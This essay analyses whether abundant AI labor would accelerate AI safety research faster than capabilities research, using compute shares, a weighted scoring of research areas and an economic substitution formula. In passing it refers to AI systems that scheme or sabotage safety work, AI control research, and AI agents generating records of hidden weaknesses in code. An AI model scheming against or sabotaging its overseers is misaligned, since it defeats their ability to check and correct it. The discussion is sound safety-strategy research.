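Testing a model for common behavior through an API takes little compute. After 10,000 questions, a team knows quite precisely how often a model flatters its users, and another million would add little precision. But when the team is looking for rare failures, the number of runs determines what it can find. Barez and colleagues also argue that tests and training based on behavior are not robust against a model that deceives its developers. If they are right, a safety program can't rely only on tests that take little compute.

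Training a model to show a flaw usually takes little compute also, because a short stretch of further training is enough to teach a model to lie. Testing whether the flaw would arise by itself in ordinary training takes much more. Researchers then have to reproduce a good part of that training, so the project is effectively a pretraining experiment.

There is direct evidence that interpretability researchers ration compute. Lieberum and colleagues write that the high cost of autoencoders limits the field's ambition, especially outside industry, and that earlier work on modern models had mostly stuck to a single layer. Templeton and colleagues chose where to place their autoencoders partly because training there took less compute. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained their most thorough tool, which connects all the layers of a model, only for the two smallest of five models.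 They trained a version that covers four layers for the three larger ones, probably because multi-layer tools, as the paper notes, take much more compute to train.

Interpretability experiments also grew as soon as they began to work. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) reports that the training data for the team's autoencoders once fit on a single chip, but had reached 100 terabytes by the time of the 2023 paper that preceded *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic explains that it doesn't invest heavily in infrastructure for an idea until it shows success, and that each success led it to build for larger experiments. The small experiments were therefore an early stage of the research, and other young branches of safety research may use little compute today for the same reason.

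The same Anthropic post, a job advertisement for engineers, is also evidence for the other side, because it lists engineering as one of the major bottlenecks to progress in interpretability. In 2024 the team had 18 members and many problems, such as shuffling 100 terabytes of data, that people solved by writing better code. AI labor could presumably do much of this work now. If a field is short of both chips and engineers, AI labor can still speed it up a good deal, at least until the engineering problems run out.

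Pretraining experiments are the clearest example of safety work that uses little compute only because compute is scarce. A team can test data filtering on models with 100 million parameters for the price of a lunch, but the people who will rely on the result care about models thousands of times larger. If chips were free, almost any such team would repeat its experiment on the largest model it could train.

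Companies may already be relaxing the limits on compute for safety research. David Africa reports that one group is spending millions more on it (Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*), and he expects the money to go into infrastructure for running research at scale. He also describes an approach at Anthropic that favors ten experiments on weak models over one expensive experiment on a big model. These are second-hand impressions, but they suggest that a safety team's compute bill can rise steeply even if each experiment stays small. AI labor would add to the bill, since agents can set up small experiments faster than people can.

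The assumed compute share of 0.2 therefore looks reasonable for a team that combines theory, probes, ordinary tests and some interpretability. It would be much too low for a team studying how pretraining shapes a model's goals. Such a team could need a larger share of compute than capabilities researchers do.

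## The case that other differences matter more than compute

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, the forum post that contains his two scenarios, Jan Wehner forecasts which areas of AI research will speed up tenfold first. He expects most capabilities areas to do so before most safety areas, even though compute limits safety research less.

Dickens doubted that safety research needs little compute. Wehner's forecast holds even if that doubt is misplaced, because it depends mainly on how well AI labor can do each field's work. In the example of the two teams, 1 percent more labor gives the safety team 0.8 percent more research effort and the capabilities team 0.4 percent more. If the safety team has to discard half of what its AI workers produce because it can't check it, the same workers might add 10 percent to the capabilities team's useful labor but only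 5 percent to the safety team's. Both teams would then gain about 4 percent more research effort, and the safety team would lose its whole advantage from needing less compute, at least for small increases in labor.

### Seven factors

Wehner chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means the factor makes a large speedup from AI more likely, so an area that needs few chips gets a high score on compute. He then took a weighted average of each area's seven scores. The table shows his weights, with averages for each field calculated from his scores.

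| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether work succeeds | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Little need for compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Low risk from scheming AI systems | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
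| Papers and code to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Overall | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capabilities research leads by 1.24 points. Its clearer feedback adds 1.18 points to that lead, but its need for compute subtracts 1.05, so the two most important factors nearly cancel out. Most of the remaining lead comes from engineering, scheming and company incentives, which each add between 0.3 and 0.4 points.

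For the two fields to draw level in Wehner's table, the weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4, which is nearly the combined weight of the other six factors. Wehner doesn't report this figure, but it follows from his scores. Without the compute factor, the weighted scores favor capabilities by 19.7 points. Safety's lead on compute is 3.62 before weighting, and 19.7 divided by 3.62 is about 5.4.

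The result also holds when other weights change. If feedback had no weight, capabilities would still be ahead, but only by 6.02 to 5.94. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected to the scheming factor. He thinks there is a good chance that AI systems at that stage won't scheme, in which case alignment research might speed up about as much as capabilities research. Wehner replied that a better model would treat the two cases separately. He had halved the weight on scheming because of this uncertainty, and said that removing the factor wouldn't change his conclusion. He is right, since capabilities would still lead by 6.34 to 5.40 without it.

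The analysis so far tests the weights but takes the scores as given, and the scores are rough. Wehner spent about a week on the project. He skimmed papers, read AI-written reports about daily work in each area, and made his own ratings. He then got ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT and combined the two sets, weighting his own against the models' 5 to 3. The models were presumably trained on much of the same public writing he read, so their ratings are a weak check on his. He describes his uncertainty as high and asks readers to take his conclusions lightly.

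### Capabilities research that needs little compute

The areas differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The table lists all ten, starting with the one Wehner considers most likely to speed up.

| Area | Field | Compute score | Feedback score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 6.62 | 7.50 | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 5.25 | 9.12 | 7.09 |
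| Data generation | Capabilities | 3.88 | 6.00 | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 4.38 | 7.38 | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability tests | Safety | 7.62 | 3.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 8.12 | 4.38 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 7.88 | 3.88 | 5.53 |
| Pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 2.12 | 7.50 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 6.75 | 3.88 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 10.00 | 1.38 | 4.04 |

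Agent scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan. Post-training is the training after pretraining that turns a model into a useful product. AI control means preventing harm from AI systems even if they are scheming, and scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people can't easily check.

Pretraining algorithms fit the compute argument well. They have the lowest compute score, and three of the five safety areas rank above them. But Wehner rates agent scaffolding and training efficiency as only moderately limited by compute. Scaffolding scores almost the same on compute as scalable oversight, a safety area. A programmer can change the scaffolding and rerun some test tasks without training a model, and an engineer trying to speed up matrix multiplication can often test new code on a single chip.

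Agent scaffolding and training efficiency would still rank highest even if the weight on compute rose to 5.4, with scores of about 7.2 and 6.6. The highest-scoring safety area, AI control, would score 6.4. All five safety areas would rise and all five capabilities areas would fall, pretraining algorithms the most, so the safety and capabilities averages would both be about 5.9.

Efficiency research also makes compute less scarce for everybody else. If AI workers find a way to train the same model with half the computation, a company can run twice as many pretraining experiments on the chips it has. Some of the added AI labor could therefore get around the compute shortage by working in areas where compute matters less. Safety teams would benefit too, but mainly in research that uses a lot of compute.

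It is less clear how much scaffolding and efficiency research can improve capabilities on their own. Wehner's average gives each research area equal weight, regardless of how much it contributes to progress. If most progress comes from pretraining and larger training runs, his average greatly overstates the value of a tenfold speedup in scaffolding.

A commenter named Joe raised a related doubt, noting that all five capabilities areas concern improvements to today's language models. None covers discoveries like the transformer, the network design behind these models, or OpenAI's experiments showing what happens when the models are made much larger. Joe said such discoveries take taste and creativity. Wehner answered that he wasn't confident in his ratings for insight, and that his forecast would be much less relevant if highly capable AI came from a different approach.

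### Feedback

An AI agent that rewrites code for a chip can time the new version, check that the output hasn't changed, and try again hundreds of times overnight without human review. Developers can also train AI systems on tasks like this, because every attempt produces a clear measure of success. Alignment theorists have no such measure, so AI labor could produce many arguments about the goals of future systems, but people would still have to work out which ones are right.

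*Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls a task "crisp" if people can verify success and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may disagree about whether a result is good. It argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. Alignment researchers most want to know whether a model will act against its makers' intentions once people are using it. They can't observe this in advance, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of behavior, signals from inside the model, and trials of a method on weaker and safer models. Deciding what this evidence implies is a fuzzy task.

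One reader of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* applied this reasoning to the two fields as a whole. The reader argued that a company can ultimately measure capabilities by an objective measure such as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only through fallible human judgment. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. The reader concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research.

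This is most convincing for theory and for judgments about future systems. It is less convincing for the experiments that make up most of current safety research, where people disagree about how good the feedback is. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated*, a ranking by someone moving into the field, gives interpretability five out of five for feedback. If researchers think they have found the feature that makes a model flatter people, they can turn it up or down and see whether the flattery changes. Wehner gives interpretability 3.88 out of 10. If he gave it a 10, it would rise from seventh to second in his ranking, just behind agent scaffolding.

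The two ratings may measure different things. Turning a feature up or down gives quick feedback on whether a method changes behavior, but not on whether researchers have understood everything in the model that matters. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated* expects that new interpretability methods will still need human insight, and one commenter on it thought that the parts of alignment research that are hardest to automate are also the most important. If so, a safety field could become ten times as fast on average while making little progress on its most important questions.

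Safety researchers can get better feedback on their methods. Wehner suggests creating more models with known flaws and building simulated contests in which one team tries to get an AI system past another team's safeguards. Because researchers know which flaws they planted, they can measure how often a method finds them. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems doing experimental alignment research could also help a great deal with testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate harder alignment work. If so, AI labor would remove some of the obstacles to using it in safety research.

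However, for better feedback alone to change Wehner's result, safety's average feedback score would have to rise from 3.43 to about 7.7, slightly above the current average for capabilities. Planted flaws are also indirect evidence, because a method that catches them may miss flaws that arise in ordinary training. If researchers let thousands of AI workers optimize for catching planted flaws, scores on that task could improve much faster than safety does.

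Some anecdotal evidence suggests that feedback isn't yet a serious obstacle. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes speedups of three to five times in safety research. Its author expects speedups of ten times or more from models that can work through more rounds of research on their own and offer better ideas, and thinks such models aren't far off. These figures are one researcher's impression, and they don't contradict Wehner's order because they leave open how much the same models would speed up capabilities research.

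### Slower tests and useful mediocre work

Feedback on capabilities may get worse as AI systems improve. In a comment on Wehner's post, Shah argued that most capabilities research aims for more capability at a given cost, so researchers have to measure capability. They can do this quickly while the systems struggle with tasks that take minutes or hours. But if an AI system can already do most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to test whether a new version is better is to give it even longer tasks and wait. Researchers then have to speed up these tests or find a quicker substitute that predicts the results.

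Shah made two exceptions. Efficiency researchers keep the model's capability constant, so they don't need to measure it. Pretraining researchers already have a good substitute, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The problem therefore affects post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding.

Wehner said Shah could see this better and was happy to defer to him, but asked why capabilities tasks would be longer and whether the argument held in every area. Shah decided that his point was more about feedback than task length.

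Ben West then asked whether safety research had more easy discoveries left to make from short tests. Shah replied that he was making a stronger claim, that safety researchers have always had to use substitutes for the natural test of alignment, and that many of these substitutes are fairly short. The natural test would be to let an AI system gain enough power to take over and see what it does, but this would take an extremely long time and was never an option.

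If Shah is right, Wehner's feedback scores for three capabilities areas are too high for the period when AI labor becomes plentiful. Lowering all three to the safety average of 3.43 would reduce the capabilities average from 6.45 to about 5.8, halving its lead over safety. In another comment on the same forum, West says that AI capabilities double every four to seven months while people's ability to measure them grows much more slowly. That supports Shah's point about capabilities, but it is also bad for safety, because tests for dangerous capabilities face the same problem.

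West also proposed an eighth factor for Wehner's list, whether quantity matters more than quality. A pile of mediocre ideas for improving pretraining is probably of little use. But AI control researchers can use a large collection of records in which an AI agent hides a weakness in code, even if the tricks would fool only amateurs. Mediocre AI systems could produce huge numbers of these records.

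Wehner agreed that this would favor AI control, data generation and perhaps dangerous capability tests. He lists data generation as capabilities research, so both safety and capabilities research would gain something. He said the factor overlaps with feedback, because many bad attempts do no harm if people can easily pick out the good ones. He mentioned the factor in his post but left it out of the model, and said it didn't affect his conclusions.

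### The trouble with adding scores

A weighted average lets strength in one factor make up for weakness in another, which is often impossible in research. Suppose a company runs all its pretraining experiments on a fixed set of chips, and extra labor can't get more out of them. The compute score for pretraining algorithms should then be 1, the lowest possible. AI labor would no longer speed up this area at all, yet its overall score would fall only from 5.37 to about 5.05, still above scalable oversight and alignment theory.

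A lack of feedback can limit a field as much as a lack of compute. If nobody can tell good theoretical work from bad, it doesn't help that alignment theory needs no chips, even though that accounts for almost three quarters of its overall score.

Economists who study automation have found a similar problem with scores that rate jobs by how many of their tasks AI can do. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reviews research in which AI takes over unbroken chains of steps, so it matters which steps are next to each other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also finds that the share of steps AI can do is misleading when the steps depend on each other. For example, suppose AI can do nine of the ten steps in both a chip-efficiency project and an interpretability project. Agents can repeat those nine steps all night if the chip engineers only have to approve the final code, but the agents have to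 stop and wait after each experiment if the interpretability researchers must judge the result before the next one starts.

Instead of an average, we can use the lower of each area's compute and feedback scores, as if the tighter limit alone determined the speedup. The lower score is for feedback in all five safety areas and for compute in all five capabilities areas. The averages are then 3.43 for safety and 4.45 for capabilities, so capabilities research still leads. But safety and capabilities areas become much more mixed in the ranking. Agent scaffolding and training efficiency remain first and second, AI control ties with post-training for third, and pretraining algorithms fall to second from last, ahead of only alignment theory. This rule is crude too, because a 4 for feedback and a 4 for compute needn't mean equally strict limits. A production formula can represent a limit on compute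 properly, but it needs measurements of research output that we can't get from Wehner's scores.

Wehner's average also combines two kinds of factors. Task length, insight and available data mostly affect when AI systems can do the work, while compute affects how much they then speed it up. Suppose AI systems can already do most of the labor in both fields, don't scheme, and are equally available to both. Only feedback and compute then remain from his list, and with equal weights the averages are 5.75 for safety and 5.98 for capabilities, which is a tie given how rough the scores are. The lead he gives capabilities research therefore comes largely from the period before AI can do safety work well, and from the chance that AI systems will sabotage that work or that companies won't put enough effort into automating it.

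## How compute share and substitutability set the speedup

Wehner's weighted average can't show what happens when a field runs short of chips, but a formula from economics can. Using it means setting aside feedback, scheming and company incentives for now, and assuming that AI systems do both fields' work equally well. That leaves only the question of how much faster each field goes if labor multiplies but the chips for experiments don't.

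### The formula

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the formula to work out whether AI systems could improve AI at an explosive rate without more chips. Their paper is about capabilities research, but the formula applies to any field that combines experiment compute with research labor. If we measure both inputs as multiples of today's amounts, and compute stays at 1, it becomes:

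speedup = [γ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- L is the field's research labor as a multiple of today's. If L = 100, AI adds 99 times the labor the field has now.
- γ (gamma) is the compute share, which is 0.2 for the illustrative safety team and 0.6 for the capabilities team.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily labor replaces compute. If labor becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to compute, a team that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more labor for each unit of compute.
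- ρ (rho) is σ in a form that makes the formula shorter. It is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ is 1, and positive when σ is above 1. For perfect substitutes it equals 1.

Suppose the safety team gets 100 times its present labor and σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. Multiplying labor's share, 0.8, by 100⁻¹ gives 0.008, and adding compute's share, 0.2, gives 0.208. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is also −1, gives about 4.8, so the team works about 4.8 times as fast.

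At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula would involve dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1, the speedup approaches L^(1 − γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. The safety team's speedup is then about 40 (100^0.8), and the capabilities team's is about 6.3 (100^0.4).

### The ceiling

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, leaving only γ inside the brackets. If compute stays the same, the speedup approaches γ^(1/ρ) and can't exceed it, no matter how much labor is added. For the capabilities team at σ = 0.5, this ceiling is 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

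The ceiling is very sensitive to σ when σ is close to 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists ceilings for a field in which compute and labor have equal weight. The ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), 32 at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91). A fairly small error in σ can therefore determine whether research reaches the ceiling almost immediately or is hardly limited by it.

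Forethought uses equal weights throughout and treats the share as less important, which is reasonable for a note about capabilities research alone. But the share matters a great deal when we compare two fields. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 3,125 for the safety team and 13 for the capabilities team.

A field's ceiling also rises in proportion to its compute. If the capabilities team's chips grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, its ceiling would rise from 1.7 to 5.5 after a year. If the safety team's chips grew at the same rate, the ratio between the two ceilings would stay the same.

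### A hundred times the labor

In the table, both teams have 100 times their present labor and no additional compute. The table covers most of the possible range of σ because estimates vary widely.

| σ | ρ | Safety speedup | Capabilities speedup | Safety advantage | Safety ceiling | Capabilities ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 56 | 3.6 |
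| 0.83 | −0.2 | 26.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 3,125 | 13 |
| 1 | 0 | 39.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | none | none |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 71 | 26 | 2.8 | none | none |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 80 | 41 | 2.0 | none | none |

Safety research speeds up more in every row. With equal labor and the same σ in both fields, the team with the lower compute share always gains more, so this part of the argument for safety doesn't depend on knowing σ.

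The safety advantage depends on σ. It is small at both ends of the table and peaks at about 6.8, when σ is around 0.86. If σ fell from 0.5 toward zero, where labor can't replace compute at all, the advantage would fall toward 1, because neither team could use the extra labor.

Nearly the same safety advantage can also occur at very different speeds of capabilities progress. The advantage is 2.9 at σ = 0.5 and 2.8 at σ = 2.58, but the capabilities team makes a year's progress in about seven months in the first case and in two weeks in the second. Anyone who has to write regulations or test a new model before its release would much prefer seven months.

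### Why the advantage peaks in the middle

If σ is 1, a 1 percent increase in labor adds 0.8 percent to the safety team's research effort and 0.4 percent to the capabilities team's, however much labor they already have. Each doubling of labor multiplies the safety team's pace by 1.74 and the capabilities team's by 1.32, so the gap keeps widening.

At σ = 0.5, each extra 1 percent of labor adds less effort as labor accumulates, because compute increasingly limits the work. Once the teams have 100 times their original labor, another 1 percent adds only 0.04 percent to the safety team's effort and 0.007 percent to the capabilities team's. Both teams are then almost at their ceilings, so the gap between them has nearly stopped widening and levels off at a factor of 3, the ratio between the ceilings.

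At σ = 2.58 the percentages are higher. After the hundredfold increase, 1 percent more labor adds 0.99 percent for the safety team and 0.92 percent for the capabilities team. The capabilities team's high compute share no longer holds it back much, because it can now use labor for most of what it used compute for.

The safety advantage therefore grows most when compute limits capabilities research but doesn't yet limit safety research as much. This is why the peak lies a little below σ = 1. At σ = 0.83, after the hundredfold increase, the effect of 1 percent more labor has fallen by about half for the capabilities team (from 0.4 to 0.21 percent) but only by about a quarter for the safety team (from 0.8 to 0.61 percent).

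### The peak with more labor

As labor grows, the peak safety advantage rises and occurs at a σ closer to 1. With ten times the labor, the peak is 2.6, at a σ of about 0.76. With 10,000 times the labor, it is about 46, at a σ of about 0.93.

If labor grows without limit and σ is below 1, both teams approach their ceilings, and the safety advantage approaches the ratio of the ceilings, (0.6/0.2)^(σ/(1 − σ)). This is 3 at σ = 0.5, about 16 at 0.71, and 243 at 0.83. If σ is above 1, compute eventually stops mattering for both teams, and the advantage approaches (0.8/0.4)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where 0.8 and 0.4 are their labor weights. This is 3.1 at σ = 2.58 and 2 for perfect substitutes. At σ = 1 the advantage is L^0.4, which grows with L without limit.

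The large values near σ = 1 matter little in practice. At σ = 0.83, the safety team would need about 14 million times its present labor to get halfway to its ceiling of 3,125. For the labor increases a company might plausibly see within a few years, an advantage of two to seven is more relevant than one of 243.

### Unequal labor

So far both teams have received the same multiple of their present labor. If the capabilities team instead gets 100 times its labor and the safety team only 10 times, then at σ = 1 the safety team's speedup is 10^0.8 and the capabilities team's is 100^0.4. Both are about 6.3, so the safety team no longer has an advantage.

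This could happen without anyone deciding to neglect safety. If only people can judge the results, and judging takes up a tenth of the work in every safety project, the team can speed up at most tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues list human judgment as a possible bottleneck in capabilities research too, where AI agents may lack the taste to choose good ideas. The example requires only that the problem be worse in safety research, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues.

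At σ = 1, the safety team keeps pace if its labor grows by at least the square root of the factor by which the capabilities team's labor grows. If capabilities labor grows 10,000-fold, for example, safety labor has to grow only 100-fold. The safety team can keep up with so much less growth because its compute share is low, at 0.2.

The amount of labor the safety team needs to keep up with the capabilities team depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. At σ = 0.5, the capabilities team reaches its ceiling early, and the safety team can match it with twice its present labor. If labor and compute are perfect substitutes, the safety team needs about 50 times its present labor. If safety got 10 times the labor and capabilities got 100 times, safety research would speed up by a factor of 3.6 and capabilities research by 1.7 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 2.58, the factors would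 be 8 for safety and 26 for capabilities. Giving the safety team less AI labor than the capabilities team therefore reduces safety's advantage most if labor is a good substitute for compute.

Economic theory suggests why the labor might become unequal. *Capital Deepening and Nonbalanced Economic Growth* (Acemoglu and Guerrieri, 2008) models an economy that accumulates capital, such as machines and buildings. The sector that uses a lot of capital then increases its output faster than the other sector, even though capital and labor move from it to the other sector. This happens because people want the two sectors' products together, so when one product becomes plentiful, its price falls and making more of the other becomes more profitable.

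Cheap AI labor would instead advance safety research relatively fast, because safety research uses a lot of labor. A company that wanted both fields to advance together would then move workers and chips to capabilities research, which would remove some of safety's advantage. But the company would have this reason to move resources only if it thought safety research was ahead of what it needed, not if it thought safety was already far behind.

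### If the two fields have different σ

The table uses the same σ for both teams, but there is no particular reason to expect two fields to be equally good at replacing compute with labor. *Capital-Labor Substitution, Structural Change and Growth* (Alvarez-Cuadrado, Long and Poschke, 2015) cites US estimates that put the elasticity between capital and labor below 1 in manufacturing and services but well above 1 in agriculture. American farmers replaced workers with machines much more thoroughly than other employers did. Between the end of the Second World War and 2000, agriculture's share of US workers fell from 14 percent to about 2 percent, while its share of fixed assets fell only from 4 percent to 1.6 percent.

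A difference in σ can outweigh the difference in compute share. If σ is 0.5 for safety research and 1 for capabilities research, a hundred times the labor speeds up safety research by a factor of 4.8 and capabilities research by a factor of 6.3, so the safety advantage is about 0.8. If the σ values are swapped, the speedups are 39.8 for safety research and 1.7 for capabilities research, and the safety advantage is 24.

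It isn't obvious which field is more flexible. Forethought argues that AI researchers have several routes to progress, each with its own σ, and will end up choosing whichever makes the best use of abundant labor. They can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, improve the software around a model, or think harder about which idea to try. This seems to favor capabilities research, where a company wants a better model and cares little how it gets one. A safety team often has to answer a particular question, such as whether ordinary pretraining makes models scheme, and progress on another question is no substitute. But a safety team that can replace an experiment with a proof has an extremely flexible route, if the theory works.

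If the fields do differ in flexibility, a company has a reason to divide labor and compute unevenly between them. In the model that Alvarez-Cuadrado and colleagues study, the more flexible sector uses more of whichever input becomes abundant and can use less of the scarce one. If capabilities research were the more flexible field, a company that wanted the most total research might therefore put most of its AI labor there and leave more chips for safety. Its safety team would then get less labor and more compute than the table assumes. To describe that case, the formula would have to let both inputs vary instead of holding compute at 1.

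### Mixed projects, idle chips and duplicated work

Projects within a field can have very different compute shares, which the field's average doesn't show. Suppose three quarters of a safety budget goes to theory, with a compute share of zero, and the rest goes to pretraining experiments, with a share of 0.8. The average share is still 0.2. At σ = 1, a hundred times the labor makes the theory 100 times as fast but the experiments only 2.5 times as fast.

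If the two kinds of work are equally useful per dollar and don't depend on each other, total progress is about 76 times as fast as before. If safety depends on the pretraining experiments, progress is only 2.5 times as fast, compared with 6.3 times for the capabilities team. The formula with a share of 0.2 gives 39.8, which is far from both results. So Dickens's doubt about safety work on frontier systems isn't resolved just because such work takes up a small part of the budget.

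The formula also assumes that a field uses all its compute, as Alvarez-Cuadrado and colleagues assume for capital and labor. But a safety team with too few engineers might leave half of its chips idle. The first doubling of labor then brings the idle chips into use and doubles output, because the team is using twice as much of both inputs. The remaining fiftyfold increase follows the formula. At σ = 0.5, the total speedup is 9.3 instead of 4.8, and the ceiling rises from 5 to 10. If safety research is short of people in this sense, its advantage would be larger than the table suggests. Teams that are already waiting for chips, as in the interpretability research that Lieberum and colleagues describe, would not get this extra gain.

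AI labor may also use up some of the chips that experiments need, in which case compute for experiments doesn't stay at 1. Models of AI progress often leave this out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, focuses on how AI labor replaces human labor and leaves how compute is divided among its roles to future research.

When many researchers work at once, some duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for a result before they can start, so progress can grow more slowly than research effort. Whitfill and Wu account for this by raising research effort to a power λ (lambda) that is at most 1. The table uses λ = 1, which means no loss. If λ were 0.5 in both fields, every speedup would shrink to its square root. At σ = 1, the safety team would then be 6.3 times as fast and the capabilities team 2.5 times as fast, so the safety advantage would be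 2.5. If only the safety team suffered this loss, both teams would be 6.3 times as fast and the advantage would disappear, just as with unequal labor.

λ could plausibly be lower in safety research, at least in theory. A thousand AI workers writing arguments about the same alignment problem may mostly rediscover the same ideas. A thousand workers testing ways to speed up different programs don't get in each other's way as much. But nobody has measured λ separately for the two fields.

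### A rationed team's true compute share

If a safety team's chips are rationed, its true compute share can be higher than the share calculated from its budget. At σ = 1, if the true share is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the team's speedup with 100 times the labor is 15.8 instead of 39.8, and the safety advantage falls from 6.3 to 2.5. If the true share is 0.6, the advantage is 1 at every σ.

A company's total spending at least shows what the company believes about its inputs. A single team's chip quota is less informative because it may reflect the company's priorities rather than anyone's view of what the team's research needs.

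A survey of managers could also give a rough estimate of γ, one that doesn't depend on the budget. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Their suggestion is aimed at capabilities research, but the same questions would suit safety teams. At σ = 1, a safety manager whose team has a true compute share of 0.2 should report 1.74 times as much progress with twice the researchers and 1.15 times as much with twice the compute. If the true share is 0.6, the answers should be about 1.3 and 1.5.

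In principle, the survey could also show whether the inputs are complements. At σ = 1, multiplying the speedups from doubling each input separately gives the speedup from doubling both. If the inputs are complements, the product is smaller, because each input is less useful on its own. For the safety team at σ = 0.5, doubling labor gives a speedup of 1.67 and doubling compute gives 1.11. Their product is 1.85, while doubling both gives 2. The survey asks managers to guess, and their guesses would have to be very precise to reveal this difference.

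### From doubling to a hundredfold increase

The survey's problem affects the whole method. Researchers can observe ordinary changes in labor and compute, where different values of σ give similar speedups, but they need to predict much larger changes, where the speedups differ widely. If labor doubles, the safety team's speedup is 1.67 at σ = 0.5, 1.74 at σ = 1, and 1.8 for perfect substitutes, and the safety advantage is about 1.3 in all three cases. If labor increases a hundredfold, the same values of σ give speedups of 4.8, 39.8 and 80.

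Forethought similarly objects that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, and calls it "truly heroic" to extend those estimates over several factors of ten. Economists chose this formula partly for its convenient mathematical properties, and there is little evidence that σ stays constant over such a range. It might be low for the first tenfold increase, while teams still organize their research around scarce labor, and then rise as they find better uses for the AI workers. Or it might start high and fall once researchers have fixed the bugs, improved the code and cut all but the necessary experiments.

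The formula also has to fail at the extremes. When σ is below 1, it implies a maximum speed that no amount of labor can exceed. But Forethought describes a thought experiment in which an unlimited number of AI workers do all the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads. They could simulate any experiment without using experiment compute, so labor could replace compute completely. This would be absurdly impractical, but it shows that enough labor could in principle exceed the formula's maximum.

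When σ is 1 or above, the formula overstates the speedup, because it implies that unlimited labor gives unlimited speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in economists' related models of technological growth. Economists have tested those models against growth of a few percent a year, and the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labor. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware speed is limited, so an experiment that trains a model for three weeks still takes three weeks even with a million researchers.

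The table is therefore more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size. A lower compute share gives a field some advantage if the two fields are otherwise alike. But an estimate such as 6.3 depends on a formula that nobody has tested for increases in labor close to a hundredfold.

### How much work is left

Whether safety research finishes in time also depends on how much work each field has left. Suppose that at the old pace, capabilities research would take 4 years to build a dangerous system, and safety research would take 30 years to learn how to control it. With 100 times the labor and σ = 0.83, capabilities research takes about 12 months and safety research a bit more than 13. Safety research finishes about a month too late, even though it speeds up 6.7 times as much as capabilities research.

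To finish first, the safety team needs an advantage greater than the ratio of its remaining work to the other team's, which here is 30/4, or 7.5. With 100 times the labor, the formula gives an advantage of at most about 6.8, so the safety team would not finish first at any value of σ. If it had 20 years of work left instead of 30, it would need an advantage of more than 5, and would finish first at σ = 0.71, 0.83 or 1, but not at 0.5 or 2.58.

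## Estimates of how far labor can replace compute

With a hundred times the labor, the illustrative capabilities team works 1.7 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 26 times as fast if σ is 2.58. Whitfill and Wu calculated the 2.58 from data on AI companies' staff and chips, and they describe it as the first empirical estimate for frontier AI research. But from the same data they also got −0.10, which in effect means that labor can't replace compute at all. The two calculations differ only in how they measure the compute that research needs.

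### How companies responded to cheaper chips

The way companies respond to prices reveals σ. If chips become half as expensive relative to researchers and a company then uses four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ as the slope in this equation:

ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The estimates assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of labor and compute for the research it wants to do, and that AI systems did none of this labor before 2025. The constant, which depends on the compute share, is separate for each company, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope.

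Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, one per company per year, but the listed date ranges add up to only 25. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial accounts where possible, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

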